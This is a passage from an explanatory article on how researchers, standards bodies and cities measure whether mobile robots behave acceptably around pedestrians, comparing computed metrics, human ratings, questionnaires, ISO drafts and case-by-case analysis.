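They also describe several robots that had long avoided collisions around their developers but ran into visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way, so the robots' low collision counts partly measured the developers' skill at avoiding them.

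Shiba and colleagues based their timing measure on this scheme and chose their two hallway situations from its list of scenarios. But the field still has no standard set of measures, according to two later studies that compared computed measures with people's opinions.

### Comparing the measures with people's ratings

Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, recorded 24 runs of a wheeled robot among people in a laboratory, three in each of eight situations. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France then watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it avoided people in advance.

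Time in intimate space and the smallest distance to a person correlated with most of these ratings. Only the time the robot took to reach its goal correlated strongly enough with the smoothness rating to count. The total amount the robot turned did not, though it seems an obvious measure of smoothness. None of the study's eleven measures recorded a person's detour or delay.

Trepella and colleagues also had software sort the runs into two groups, once by the ratings and once by the measures. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, all eleven measures together scored −0.04 and the best subset scored 0.54. But that subset was the best of 2,047 combinations tried on only 24 runs, so some combination would probably have fitted well by luck.

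In a larger second study, *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected scores from 0 to 1 for thousands of journeys, most of them simulated, and trained a neural network to predict the scores. The table shows how some of the measures correlated with people's scores on journeys not used to train the network. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while Spearman's ρ compares only their order.

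| Measure | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches its goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.009 | 0.397 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Share of time within 0.4 metres of someone | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Share of time within 0.8 metres of someone | −0.184 | −0.252 |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Total turning by the robot | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Trained network | 0.797 | 0.684 |

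With 211 journeys in the test, a correlation weaker than about 0.14 could easily be due to chance. The two figures for smallest distance probably differ so much because an extra half metre matters when a robot is close but hardly at all when it is far away. Even the best single measure has a ρ of only about 0.42, so ranking robots by it would often conflict with the judgments of the people who watched them.

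The trained network does much better, partly because it takes the robot's task into account. A language model first rates qualities of the task such as urgency and risk. When the task was to find a fire extinguisher, the network gave the robot's slowest journeys scores near zero. When the robot was carrying samples of a deadly virus, high speed lowered its score more.

But the network would not detect the offence in the café. Its inputs include how many people are near the robot and how close they are, but not who is with whom or which way they are facing. With nobody within 0.8 metres, it could not distinguish the queue from four strangers standing about. The training scores also came from a narrow group. Of 49 raters, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues kept 22, dropping those who had skipped control questions, contradicted themselves or differed too much from the average opinion. Some in that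 last group may have had good reasons to object.

In both studies, people judged the robot from above. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the feeling of sharing a space with it.

### Asking people directly

Questionnaires can reach people who did share the space. A common one is the Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS), on which people rate how strongly they associate a robot with 18 words. Six concern warmth, such as "compassionate", six concern competence, such as "reliable", and six concern discomfort, such as "awkward" or "scary". Researchers can use it to compare very different robots, but it measures people's general impressions of a robot rather than their judgement of a particular action. Someone could rate the robot in the café as competent, reliable and not at all scary, and still think it should not have pushed in.

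Most bystanders on a street never answer a survey about a robot. A robot might pass 1,000 people and annoy 100 of them. If 2 percent of the annoyed people and 10 percent of the others fill in a form, about 2 percent of the answers will come from annoyed people. If instead 20 percent of the annoyed people and 2 percent of the others respond, the figure will be 53 percent, even though the robot behaved the same way. Offering more forms doesn't correct this, and Francis and colleagues warn that frequent requests for feedback disturb the situation researchers want to measure. Interviews may also miss people who crossed the road to avoid the robot.

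Francis and colleagues nevertheless say that the gold standard is to ask the people who experienced the encounter. That is reasonable in an experiment where every participant answers. In public, a questionnaire can show why some people minded, but it is a poor way to estimate how many did.

### Written rules for public robots

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a series of standards, ISO 4448, to supply behavioural "rules of the road" for what it calls public-area mobile robots. So far it has published only the overview, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), which sets no requirements because it is a technical report.

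The overview defines a bystander as someone near a robot who is uninvolved, inattentive, unprotected or untrained. This improves on industrial standards written for instructed workers. The overview also turns the tacit rule about distance into a number. An authority sets a "shy distance", the minimum that a robot must try to keep from bystanders, and individual rules use multiples of it. ISO's examples are 0.5 shy distances for a robot passing another robot and 3.0 for one following a person. The larger multiple codifies the tacit rule against walking close behind a stranger. If a city set the shy distance at 0.6 metres, a robot would have to stay 1.8 metres behind a pedestrian.

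The parts that would contain most of the rules are still at an early stage:

- Part 3 covers how far ahead a robot should anticipate trouble. ISO registered the project in May 2026, and a working group has prepared a draft. The proposal blames "myopic" planning only two or three seconds ahead for jerky movements that violate social norms, and calls for movement that shows a robot's intentions.
- Part 5 covers where robots may go on pedestrian routes. It was still a proposal in July 2026.
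- Part 7 covers behaviour on those routes, and Part 8 covers signals to people. ISO received both proposals in May 2024, and Part 7 and Part 8 had not moved on by the end of that year.

If the series is completed, it could therefore put the rules about distance, following and showing intentions into writing. Cities Today also reports proposed principles that would require robots to give way to people and not alarm them. Civil inattention and queues for service are harder to find in the plans. The overview defines 14 terms, but "group", "queue" and "glance" are not among them. The robot in the café would comply with any shy distance up to 1.5 metres.

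A separate draft, ISO's *Robotics*, Part 7, describes a test of whether a robot can travel around people "without affecting the human's behaviour". Testers would record the robot's travel time and changes in people's walking speed. This is close to the delay measure and would detect the stop in the corridor, but people in a queue have no walking speed to change. The stated aim is stricter than what pedestrians expect of each other, since two people passing in a corridor normally both adjust. The committee's comment period closed in April 2025, and the draft was still at the same stage in May 2026.

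### The dispute over counting

Ethnomethodologists object that counting violations leaves out the sequence of events that made each act a breach. In the corridor example, the traveller and the robot are both still between the two- and three-second marks. The robot may have halted for no visible reason, and she hesitated because she couldn't tell what it would do. Or she may have paused to read a sign, and the robot stopped to give her room. The robot was at fault in the first case and considerate in the second, but the coordinates and the 1.4-second delay are the same in both.

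Tracking people more often would partly answer the objection by showing who stopped first, but it wouldn't show what each stop meant to the other party. Brown and colleagues studied their airport clips moment by moment for this reason. Counting events also requires someone to decide in advance which ones are alike. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) describes a related difficulty, which is that programming rights of way turns "fluid social negotiations into rigid algorithmic decisions".

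Engineers can reply that nobody can compare or regulate fleets without counting violations. Suppose one company's robots obstruct people in 5 percent of encounters and another's in 4 percent. A city would need about 6,700 encounters with each fleet to have a good chance of detecting that difference. By comparison, Brown and colleagues transcribed 22 clips. Transcripts can show that a robot misled a mother and her child, but not whether a software update made such incidents less common.

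Regulation needs numbers, as the engineers argue, but the ethnomethodologists are right that these numbers don't define a breach. This matters most once a company's permit depends on the score. A company that has to reduce detours and close passes may adjust its robots to do well on both, but these measures would give it no reason to stop them from taking places in queues. Slowing the whole fleet down can also cause problems. *Pedestrian* (2025) reports a field test in which slow robots caused congestion and fast ones caused stress.

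### Using both

Shiba and colleagues combined ratings, timing and interviews, and the results from one method helped correct misreadings of another. Judged by timing alone, the early lane change would have seemed pointless, but one participant said it gave "a sense of efficiency" because they could just keep going. The interviews also helped explain the inconclusive ratings at the blind corner, where many people had barely noticed a difference between the robot's behaviours.

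For larger projects, Francis and colleagues propose a cycle in which researchers look for recurring problems in recordings from real places, turn them into defined scenarios, and test new software on those scenarios before returning to the field. The airport clip of the robot that stopped and then drove into a family's new path could become such a test. Researchers would analyze the clip closely to establish what went wrong, and engineers could then count how often each version of the software repeated the mistake.

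A city could also combine the methods in an audit. Say the software measures 10,000 encounters and flags 300 of them for close passes, delays or sudden stops. Reviewers watch all 300, with the seconds before and after, and judge that 120 were breaches. They also watch 300 of the other 9,700, chosen at random, and find 6. That suggests about 194 breaches among the encounters that the software passed:

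6/300 × 9,700 = 194.

The estimated total is 314 breaches, or about 3 percent of encounters, and the software found fewer than half of them. The random sample is essential because no other part of the audit could turn up the robot in the café. But the sample is small, so the number of missed breaches could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 420. Watching more clips would narrow that range.

The reviewers should include wheelchair users and blind pedestrians. All of them would need video or detailed descriptions of the 600 encounters, so the audit would still involve recording strangers. The city could delete the video of the other 9,400 encounters and keep only the tracks.
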